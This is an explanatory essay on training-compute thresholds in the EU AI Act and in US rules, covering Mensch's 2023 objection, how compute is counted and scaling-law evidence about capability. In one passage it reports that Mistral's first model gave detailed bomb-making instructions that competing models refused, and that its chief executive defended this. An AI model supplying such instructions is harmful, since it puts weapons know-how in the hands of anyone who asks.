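# Whether training-compute thresholds for AI rules are justified, and whether the systemic risks behind them are speculative

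## The 2023 dispute over regulating large AI models

Developers train a large AI model by running huge quantities of text, images or other data through it while computers adjust the model's internal numbers, step by step, until its output improves. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's training compute. Since 2023, several governments have used training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny, and the cut-off they set is called a compute threshold. The best-known threshold is in the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Once a model's training compute passes 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), the authorities presume that it poses "systemic risk", roughly a danger to the public or to society at scale, and its developer takes on additional duties. People were arguing over whether such a rule is justified before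 legislators had finished the Act, and a French entrepreneur made one of the sharpest objections in November 2023.

### Mensch's objection

On 16 November 2023, in the last weeks of negotiations on the Act, Arthur Mensch posted on X to object to the duties that negotiators wanted to put on foundation models, which can do many different tasks and which other firms build into their own products. Mensch is chief executive of Mistral AI, a French company that former DeepMind and Meta researchers had founded only months earlier. He wrote that the Act had started as product safety law, which obliges manufacturers to make a product safe for its intended and foreseeable uses before they sell it. He compared foundation models to engines and wrote, "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage" (quoted in Willison 2023). He added that nobody regulates the programming language C, even though criminals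 can write malware in it, and that he saw nothing in how language models behave that justified treating them differently.

He then argued that the term "systemic risk" had no clear definition and that talk of such risks belonged to philosophy, because it assumed that AI would progress exponentially while scaling laws predicted diminishing returns. A scaling law is a curve that researchers fit to past training runs. Typically, each tenfold increase in compute removes about the same fraction of the model's remaining prediction error, so each further gain is smaller in absolute terms and takes ten times as much compute.

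Mensch still wanted discussion of large-scale risk to accompany technical progress, but he objected to giving it a place in product safety law. If legislators insisted on sorting models by capability, meaning what a model can do when tested, he thought the least bad method was to evaluate the model after training, followed by a compute threshold. Citing his post as a flat rejection of thresholds, or of all debate about large-scale risk, leaves out these points.

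His opening premise was sound. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the December 2023 deal, says the Act has the structure of harmonised European product safety regulation, with the provider of the finished AI system as the manufacturer. The appeal to scaling laws is weaker. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper that argued for regulating the most capable models, granted that these laws reliably predict only the error on the training task, such as guessing the next word. That error did not then reliably predict how well a model would do any particular job. A flattening error curve therefore doesn't show that abilities are flattening, or that they are growing exponentially.

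Mensch had already expressed similar views in Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (4 October 2023), where he called Mistral's models "middleware" and put the responsibility for safe distribution on whoever makes the application. Mistral had just released its first model, which gave detailed bomb-making instructions that competitors' models refused to give. He said this was not a mistake, because the model should be able to answer anything and developers should then restrict it with tools that companies like Mistral ought to supply.

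The AI researcher François Chollet had taken a similar view three days before the post. As Willison recorded, Chollet compared compute caps on AI models to transistor limits on electronics and predicted that the caps would age badly. But he was criticizing caps, which forbid larger models, whereas a European-style threshold allows them and imposes duties on their developers.

### From the first draft to 10^25

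*Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (Bommasani, Hau and colleagues, 2024) dates the European Commission's white paper on AI to February 2020 and the first draft of the Act to April 2021. The draft classified AI by use. It banned a few uses, set strict rules for high-risk ones and required transparency in some others. The Commission estimated that no more than 5 to 15 per cent of applications would count as high-risk. A model without a fixed use fitted none of these categories, and its maker only had to cooperate with the firms that built on it.

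The national governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU under a rotating presidency, changed their position on whether the act should cover general-purpose AI. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, the Slovenian presidency left it out, and the French presidency then included it wherever it might be used for a high-risk purpose. The Council settled its position on 6 December 2022, days after the launch of ChatGPT. Under that text, a model's maker could avoid the rules by excluding high-risk uses in its terms.

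The European Parliament was slower, so it had time to react to ChatGPT. On 14 June 2023 it voted to impose duties on foundation models regardless of how they would be used. With help from independent experts, developers would have to look for foreseeable dangers to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, to the environment, and to democracy and the rule of law, and then reduce them. Developers of generative models, which produce text or images, would have additional transparency duties. VentureBeat describes this as a tiered approach and places Mistral at the forefront of the lobbying against it. During talks between Parliament, the Council and the Commission that autumn, the tiers came to depend on capability, with the heaviest duties for the most capable models.

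In November, France, Germany and Italy pushed for the makers of foundation models to regulate themselves, with binding rules only for those who offered high-risk applications. Fortune (2023) used OpenAI's products as an example, explaining that the rules would cover the ChatGPT application but not GPT-4, the model underneath. France opposed duties on this class of technology even though its own presidency had first written the class into the Council's text.

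In reply, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale technological risks, criticised the proposed substitutes in *Protect the EU AI Act*. It argued that nobody can enforce a voluntary code of conduct, and that the Commission had been unable to stop X from leaving the EU's code on disinformation. It also argued that model cards, the short descriptions that developers publish of their own models, depend on the developer's own judgement, and that any flaw in a widely used model would reappear in the products built on it, whose makers would know less about the cause. *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l’intelligence artificielle*, an opinion piece published in Le Monde on 27 November 2023, also warned that giving up on ambitious rules would weaken Europe's historical position.

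Both sides had a financial interest in the outcome. Mistral made foundation models, so duties on models would fall on Mistral, while duties on applications would fall largely on its customers. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represented 45,000 enterprises and which the Institute cited as an ally on this point, had the opposite interest, because smaller firms building on other companies' models would carry whatever burden the model makers escaped.

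The negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December 2023. Every provider of a general-purpose AI model, the Act's name for what the debate had called a foundation model, would have to provide documentation and adopt a copyright policy. Providers of models with systemic risk would also have to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft or attack. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have systemic risk, but its provider may contest this. Much of this was still provisional when the deal was announced, and Meyer (2023) noted two days later, in *A lot of people aren’t happy with Europe’s new AI Act*, that hard details had yet to emerge.

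The origin of Europe's threshold is harder to establish. During the talks, proposals ranged from 10^21 to 10^26. *Frontier AI Regulation* had offered 10^26 in July as an example of a simple rule, and the United States adopted the same figure in an executive order on AI that October. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist and one of the most thorough critics of these rules, thinks the American order probably shaped the European discussion. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she reports finding no policy that explained why its threshold should not be higher or lower. The legal analysis of the deal makes a similar criticism, that nobody had made clear how the "sufficiently dangerous capabilities" of the July paper related to the systemic risks of the Act, or why Europe's threshold was ten times lower.

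Some critics thought that even the lower threshold was too high. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, published an article on 13 December arguing that the danger of releasing powerful models openly begins well below it, perhaps at 10^23. Gabriele Mazzini, the principal drafter of the Act's first version, told a Swiss newspaper in September 2025 that "Under the influence of alarmism and time pressure solid laws are not created," a remark quoted at the top of Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* Haste is a reason to doubt a threshold but does not show that it is wrong.

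By March 2025, Mensch had partly accepted the Act, saying it may have been premature and too focused on technology but was "in a workable state" (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU's AI regulation is far from ideal but is 'workable'*). Four months later, Mistral signed an open letter asking for a two-year pause (MLex, 2025, *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act*).

In 2026, Mensch told a French commission of inquiry that modern models can orchestrate attacks on computer systems, find vulnerabilities and suggest ways to exploit them, according to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France against letting Anthropic's Mythos scan military*. He added that Mistral's own models could find the same weaknesses as Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. He was warning against dependence on American suppliers, and he had a competing product to sell. Still, he was now describing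 one large-scale danger in practical terms, whereas in 2023 he had seen no reason in the behaviour of these models to change the rules. His statement is not evidence for the other dangers classed as systemic risks, some of which remain as conjectural as he claimed.

### What the number measures

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation: one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of the kind computers perform on numbers with a decimal point. It is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which is a speed. A threshold counts the total, as an odometer counts kilometres. One rough way to estimate it is to multiply three quantities:

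training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of training

The negotiators in the 2023 talks were choosing between rules that would have applied to very different numbers of developers. A developer with 10,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second, would perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second in total. It would reach 10^25 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. It would reach 10^21, the lowest figure from the talks, in a little over four minutes, and would need more than nine months to reach 10^26.

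Regulators like to use training compute as a measure for practical reasons. Hooker, though critical of it, notes that the count is the same on any hardware and that the few cloud companies hosting most large training runs could in principle infer it. A developer can also estimate it from the plan for the run, before there is a finished model to test.

The law uses compute, which is easy to measure, as a proxy for risk, which is hard to measure. This assumes that compute indicates capability and that capability indicates risk. Either assumption can fail on its own. A developer may use a great deal of compute badly and get a mediocre model. Hooker gives an example of the second assumption failing, in which two models take the same compute but the developer of one has trained it further to behave safely. Judged by compute alone, both models would be rated equally risky. *Risk thresholds for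 frontier AI* (2024), which supports compute thresholds, still calls training compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk".

### Three meanings of "justified"

People who ask whether a compute threshold is justified may mean any of three questions, and Mensch answers each in his post.

Mensch's argument about diminishing returns suggests that training compute is becoming a weaker indicator of risk. *Frontier AI Regulation* supported the link between compute and risk by citing the record of models improving at many tasks as developers scaled up their training. Hooker calls the relationship "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and notes that smaller models keep overtaking larger ones. Evidence about actual models can decide between these claims, but how strong the link must be depends on how the authorities use the compute figure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* would use it to select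 models for closer scrutiny, but never as the sole basis for deciding whether a model is safe enough. A fairly weak proxy is adequate for selecting models, but it would be reckless to rely on one to decide whether they are safe.

Part of the dispute is over whether the state may act on a risk that is still uncertain. That depends on what a legislature owes to people who may be harmed and to firms that may be burdened for nothing. Facts about AI, including training compute, can inform that judgment but not settle it. Hooker points out that the European threshold would at first catch only a handful of models, and the American one none then in use. Both are therefore precautionary, because they rest on a belief that future models will bring dangers that present ones do not. Mensch argued that such beliefs do not belong in product safety law. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*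 (2025) also traces the Act's definition of systemic risk in part to product safety and market regulation, but it finds the definition too narrow for that reason. The definition requires a significant impact on the EU market, so it fits badly with harm to politics or social relations.

Whether a compute threshold is justified depends partly on whether a better test exists and is practical to apply. Mensch preferred to evaluate the trained model, which measures capability more directly but can only happen once the model exists. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* also mentions the cost of running such tests and the difficulty of getting access to closed models. Hooker would combine several measures into an index and adjust the cut-off as the field changes. The Act itself allows officials to consider other criteria, such as benchmark results and the number of users, but *Training Compute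 Thresholds* (2024) judged the figure of 10^25 to be the most concrete test it offered. A developer could at least calculate in advance whether a planned model would exceed that figure.

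## How a compute threshold turns a number into legal duties

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer whose planned model will exceed 10^25 training operations must deal with the European Commission, the EU's executive body, which alone enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Act calls a company a "provider" if it develops such a model, or has one developed, and offers it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not the company is based in Europe.

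### From the number to a classification

The extra duties depend on a model's capabilities, and training compute serves as evidence of them. The duties apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) of the Act defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have such capabilities unless the provider shows otherwise. That figure was still in the text in late July 2026, after lawmakers had amended other parts of the Act.

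The lawmakers explained their choice of compute in *Recital 111* of the Act. They called it "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" when the Act entered into force, and noted that people might understand a model's full range of abilities better once it was on the market.

The definition of high-impact capabilities moves with the state of the art, but the 10^25 threshold stays the same until the Commission amends it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do not tie these capabilities to a fixed level, and the Commission expects the bar to rise. A new model can therefore exceed 10^25 and still lag well behind the most advanced models. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

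Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider's first step is to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that its model will meet it. Developers book their computers well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total training compute before they start pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and describe how the provider calculated it. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep monitoring the total during development.

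With the notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception. The burden of proof is on the provider, and its most promising argument is that the model will not match the most advanced ones. The provider can support this with benchmark results or, if training is unfinished, with forecasts from scaling analyses. The early deadline makes this harder, because a developer that notifies before training has no model to test, and scaling laws predict a model's training error better than they predict its abilities. The Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds 10^25, which should help a provider whose model is only slightly above that threshold.

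The Commission will not accept the argument that the provider has made the model safe, because it regards safeguards as a way of carrying out the duties, not a reason to be exempt from them. Hooker's two models, which took the same compute although one had extra safety training, would both stay in the regulated class. The duties still apply while a provider contests the classification. If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider, who must notify it again if the facts change substantially. Before rejecting them, the Commission must show the provider a draft decision and let it respond.

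A model below the threshold can still end up in the same class. The Commission may designate it, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The law firm page Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

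- the number of parameters, which are the internal values that training adjusts;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- training compute, or a stand-in such as the cost, duration or energy use of training;
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use;
- reach in the EU market;
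- the number of registered end users.

The Act sets a figure only for market reach, presuming a high impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. Once six months have passed since a designation, a provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider it.

Designation allows the Act to cover small but unusually capable models. It will usually come late, because nobody can count a model's users before release or run a full set of evaluations before the model has been trained. It also depends on officials noticing the model. The compute presumption, by contrast, can apply before training starts.

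### The duties, and the powers added in August 2026

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reprints Article 55, which sets four duties for providers of models in the higher class, on top of the documentation and copyright duties that every provider has. The provider must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on against attack and theft. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are normally exempt from some of the basic duties, but not if the model is in the higher class.

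The Commission expects providers to take measures in proportion to the risks, so two models on the same side of the threshold may need very different safeguards. The law sets no minimum result for any of these duties. Until European standards exist, providers can show compliance by following an approved code of practice.

The duties applied from 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, demand access to a model to evaluate it, require a provider to reduce risks, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Providers that put a model on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make it comply.

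The change in practice may be smaller than the list of powers suggests. On its page about the August date, the European Commission says most relevant providers had already signed the code of practice, and its AI Office had been holding "technical compliance dialogues" with them for a year. It plans to continue these talks and use the formal powers where they are not enough.

### What counts as training compute

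For the 10^25 threshold, the Commission generally counts all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes pre-training and fine-tuning (shorter training that adapts the model afterwards). It also includes the compute used to generate synthetic data (training material produced by a model), unless that data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. A developer that builds on the weights of existing models (the parameter values learned in training) must add the compute that went into those weights.

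The Commission does not count compute used for evaluations, safety tests, failed experiments, or research that helped only by teaching the developers something. It also excludes the training of auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores the main model's answers. In distillation, a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger "parent". The parent's own training does not count towards the smaller model's total, which could matter a good deal. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10^25 operations to train a large model, then distils a small one from it using 10^24, including the operations needed to generate the parent's outputs. The small model would be at a tenth of the threshold, however much of the parent's ability it had gained, and only designation could bring it into the higher class.

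Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who defend compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*, would count only pre-training compute. They argue that scaling-law research relates performance to pre-training compute, and that developers fine-tune the same model too often for constant recounting to be practical. They also argue that fine-tuning adds little to the total, usually about 1 per cent and up to about 14 per cent in the largest ordinary case they knew of in 2024. Yet they cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. If so, counting the compute used for those improvements would not solve the problem either, because it barely changes the total even where the improvements greatly change what the model can do.

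The Commission uses a second, much lower number to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. A model meets the indicator if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or generate images or video from text. For this test, the Commission counts only the operations that directly contribute to updating the parameters. The number is a guide, and a model can exceed it without being general-purpose. One that only transcribes speech or only plays chess is outside the rules even at 10^24 operations.

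Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) records that the Commission had first proposed 10^22 operations. It raised the figure after deciding that some of its reference models, which academic groups and non-profits had trained purely for research, did not represent the models the Act was aimed at. The eight models on its final list have very roughly one billion parameters each and took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 operations to train. The one with the most parameters took the least compute because its developer trained it on comparatively little data.

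### How near a model can lie to the line

Providers may estimate compute in any sound way, provided that they believe the result is accurate to within 30 per cent. One method is the calculation from chips, speed and time in the previous section. The other starts from the model. For a standard large language model, the approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments the model processes. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to calculate how the parameter should change. Together these give the factor of 6.

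Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. So:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is nearly four times the European threshold. Changing the inputs shows how easily a developer could end up on either side.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Against 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Nearly four times over |
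| 405 billion | 4.1 trillion | 9.96 × 10^24 | Just under |
| 107 billion | 15.6 trillion | 1.00 × 10^25 | Just over |
| 100 billion | 15.6 trillion | 9.4 × 10^24 | 6 per cent under |
| 70 billion | 15.6 trillion | 6.6 × 10^24 | About a third under |
| 70 billion | 24 trillion | 1.01 × 10^25 | Just over |

The 100-billion-parameter model is hard to classify. If its developer uses another 7 per cent of compute on fine-tuning and synthetic data, the model crosses the line under the Commission's method of counting but stays below it under Heim and Koessler's. The permitted error is larger than the model's distance from the line under either method. If the estimate is 9.4 × 10^24, the true total could be anywhere from about 6.6 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25. For any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the true total could fall on either side of the line.

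The threshold falls between the 100-billion-parameter model and the 107-billion-parameter one, but it isn't plausible that only the larger model is dangerous. Any sharp line, such as a speed limit or a voting age, separates cases that barely differ. The Act reduces this problem a little by letting a provider just above the threshold contest the presumption and letting the Commission designate a model just below it.

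The Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as a new provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator, it asks whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, or another 5.2 trillion tokens of training. A company that adapted the model with a billion tokens of its own documents would use about 2.4 × 10^21 operations, roughly one five-thousandth of that. If a company cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk.

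A modifier that passes this mark with a model in the higher class takes on the higher duties and must notify the Commission because, in the Commission's view, the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen the effects of so large a change. The Commission accepts that few modifications are this large today. The rule has the same weakness already seen with fine-tuning. If a small amount of later training can add a great deal of ability, a modifier may change a model significantly and stay far below a third. The indicator would then be misleading, and officials would have to go back to assessing what the modification did.

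### Thresholds in the United States

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for training a model. Developers above it had to tell the federal government about planned and ongoing training, who held the model's weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of red-teaming (adversarial testing). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and states then took the lead, including California with SB 53, New York with the RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315.

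California kept the figure of 10^26. According to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), SB 53 covers anyone who has trained a model above that threshold or started to. Every covered developer must publish a transparency report describing each new model and its intended uses. "Large frontier developers", those with annual gross revenue above $500 million, must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must include their assessments in the reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts this public disclosure with the EU's approach, under which similar information goes directly to regulators.

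Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained in a memorandum that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the legislature had originally used compute to define a large developer as well, and the amendments replaced that test with the $500 million revenue figure. They also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

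| Measure | Compute threshold | Revenue test | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25, as a rebuttable presumption | None | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 | None | Notify the government; report on security of the weights; share red-teaming results | Revoked January 2025 |
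| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Above $500 million a year for the heavier duties | Transparency reports and incident reporting; for large developers, a published risk framework | In effect since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Above $500 million a year for the heavier duties | Disclosures and incident reporting; for large developers, a published risk framework that they must follow | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

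Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is well above the European threshold but well below all the American ones. Meta would have had to train it on about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26. The penalties also differ. California caps its penalty at $1 million per violation, which is very little for a developer with billions in revenue, whereas European fines increase with the company's turnover.

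The revenue test protects small firms, which compute thresholds used to do by themselves. Heim and Koessler count this as an advantage of compute thresholds, because training costs money and a high threshold therefore automatically spares small firms. They also expect this protection to fade as computing gets cheaper and less wealthy developers can afford runs of the same size. A separate revenue test lets a state keep its compute threshold unchanged without putting the full burden on start-ups. But revenue has no obvious connection to danger. If a developer with $200 million in revenue trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, California would require a transparency report but no risk framework. If a richer company trained the same model, it would face heavier duties.

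### Selecting a model and permitting one

None of these measures prohibits training a model above the threshold or requires a permit to do so. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung draw the relevant distinction between an initial filter, which picks out models for closer examination, and a risk acceptance criterion, which sets the conditions under which someone may go ahead with a risky activity.

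Other industries set numerical limits on acceptable risk. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators regard a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Each figure is the probability of a specified harm. A threshold of 10^25 operations measures neither the likelihood nor the severity of a harm, and Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung conclude that compute should serve only as a filter.

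They would base later decisions on better indicators. Tests of what a model can do would be the main trigger for safety measures, including a pause in development if necessary. Direct estimates of risk would be the ideal basis, but they are still too unreliable to settle a decision, so for now they should mainly help determine which capabilities call for action.

Errors are also more harmful when a threshold triggers a licence requirement than when it serves as a filter. If a filter catches a harmless model, the developer pays for unnecessary evaluations and paperwork, whereas a licence requirement could keep a useful model from being built at all. Either system can miss a dangerous model below the threshold, but under licensing, developers and customers might also take that model to be officially safe.

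The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP is mostly a filter, but it also imposes duties directly. A provider whose model crosses it immediately owes all four Article 55 duties, including cybersecurity, even if no one has shown that the model is dangerous. Heim and Koessler accept such precautions provided that developers can drop them if they prove unnecessary. The Act meets that condition only in part, since a provider can leave the class by showing that its model is less capable than the leading models, but not by showing that its safeguards work. The Commission comes closer to deciding which risks are acceptable when it uses its power to withdraw a model, but crossing the threshold does not by itself trigger that power.

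Examples of large harmless models and small dangerous ones would almost defeat the case for a licensing rule based on compute, but a few of them are weak evidence against a filter. Critics of a filter have to show that it misses too many of the models that matter, or burdens too many that do not, compared with any other test officials could apply as early.

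## Whether more training compute makes models more capable

A filter based on training compute works only if compute is a reasonable guide to what models can do. Mensch doubted this in 2023 because of scaling laws, which he had studied at DeepMind. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), the source of the best-known scaling law for language models, lists him among the researchers who contributed equally.

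### What the 2022 scaling law predicts

The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens of text. They recorded each model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. If a model gives a low probability to the token that really comes next, its loss is high. The team wanted to know how a developer should divide a fixed amount of compute between making the model larger and training it on more text. One of their three methods was to fit this formula to the results:

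L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss at the end of training, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even the best possible predictor would have, because what a person will write next is never fully predictable. A/N^a is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the loss added by its limited training data. A and B set the scale of these two terms, and the exponents a and b determine how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

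The team concluded that developers should increase model size and training text in equal proportion, which in practice came to about 20 tokens per parameter. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so at that ratio it is 120 × N². A model at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP would then have about 289 billion parameters and 5.8 trillion training tokens. Its predicted loss is:

1.69 + 406.4/(2.89 × 10^11)^0.34 + 410.7/(5.77 × 10^12)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.11 = 1.85

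The same calculation for a tenth and for ten times as much compute gives the fourth column below.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1.918 | 1.960 |
| 10^25 | 289 billion | 5.8 trillion | 1.851 | 1.912 |
| 10^26 | 913 billion | 18.3 trillion | 1.804 | 1.880 |

Mensch was right that the law predicts diminishing returns. With the 2022 constants, the first tenfold increase in training compute lowers the loss by 0.067 and the second by 0.047. This raises the probability that a model typically gives to the correct next token (a geometric average) from 14.7 per cent to 15.7 and then to 16.5. A perfect predictor would reach 18.5. Halving the avoidable part of the loss takes about a hundred times as much compute.

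The last column uses corrected constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a plot in the original paper and found that the published formula fitted them poorly. This was partly because the original team had rounded the exponent b from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the paper. The original team also confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected constants make the two improvements even smaller, at 0.048 and 0.032, which slightly strengthens Mensch's point.

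None of these figures was measured on a real model at 10^25 FLOP. In the experiment where the team fixed compute and varied model size, the largest budget was 3 × 10^21 FLOP, more than 3,000 times smaller. Researchers still disagree about the fitting procedure (*Ambiguous Fits*, 2026) and the formula itself. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula, which did better in most of its tests on models outside the fitted range. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget, and that many developers deliberately train a smaller model for longer because it is cheaper to run. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on almost 39 tokens per parameter.

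Despite diminishing returns, progress can also stay steady over time if developers multiply their compute by the same factor every year. With the 2022 constants, each tenfold increase removes roughly 29 per cent of the remaining avoidable loss. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs had been growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months. But the scaling law does imply that progress from scaling alone gets steadily more expensive, so it could stop when the money, chips or text run out.

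### Why a small drop in loss can matter a great deal

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute budget as DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters (70 billion against 280 billion) but was trained on more than four times as much text. The formula gives losses of about 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher, a difference of less than 0.06, which is smaller than the drop between 10^24 and 10^25 in the table. Yet Hoffmann and colleagues reported that Chinchilla averaged 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, which was more than 7 points above Gopher.

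The gains also varied widely by subject. Chinchilla scored 70 per cent in anatomy, compared with Gopher's 56, but it did worse than Gopher in college mathematics (32 against 37) and econometrics. The two models tied in machine learning. Small changes to the training method, including a different optimiser, may have contributed to these differences. The formula could not have predicted which subjects would improve, because its only output is the average error over all kinds of text. That average may fall because of better grammar, recall of facts or reasoning.

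Larger models may still gain abilities that developers did not expect, and researchers have argued since 2022 about how large these surprises are. Some found that scores on certain tasks, such as multi-step arithmetic, stayed near chance until models passed a certain size, then rose steeply. They called these abilities emergent. If they are right, a model could have a dangerous ability that smaller models showed no sign of. Others replied that the jump comes from the way the tests are marked. Suppose a task needs ten correct steps in a row and earns no credit otherwise. A model that gets each step right half the time completes the task in 0.1 per cent of attempts. At 80 per cent per step it succeeds in 11 per cent, and at 95 per cent in 60 per cent. Steady improvement on single steps can therefore look like an ability appearing from almost nothing when researchers measure only whole tasks.

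The second group explains many of the jumps well, and its explanation suggests measuring the steps. But a person who wants a working program, or a working attack on a computer network, needs the whole chain to succeed. On that measure the jump is real, even if the right test could have predicted it. It also isn't obvious beforehand which steps to measure. *Agentic Large Language Models* treats emergent abilities as one of several departures from the usual scaling pattern, along with inverse scaling, where larger models do worse at a task.

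By the same arithmetic, shrinking gains per step can produce growing gains in the length of task a model can finish. A model that gets 99 per cent of steps right has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. Raising its accuracy by half a percentage point, to 99.5 per cent, doubles that length to about 138 steps. Real errors are not this regular, because a model can notice some of its mistakes and fix them. Still, slower improvement in the error rate per step would not be enough to conclude that models will soon stop becoming more useful or more dangerous.

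### The record since 2023

Individual benchmarks don't track progress well over several years because the best models eventually get almost everything right. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI development, therefore combines more than three dozen benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each model needs at least four scores to be included. The scale's units are arbitrary, and Epoch sets them by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

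METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, uses a measure that is easier to interpret. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed human experts on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and had AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the time human experts take on tasks that the model is predicted to complete half the time. The researchers found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

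| Model | Released | Capabilities Index | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 141.8 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
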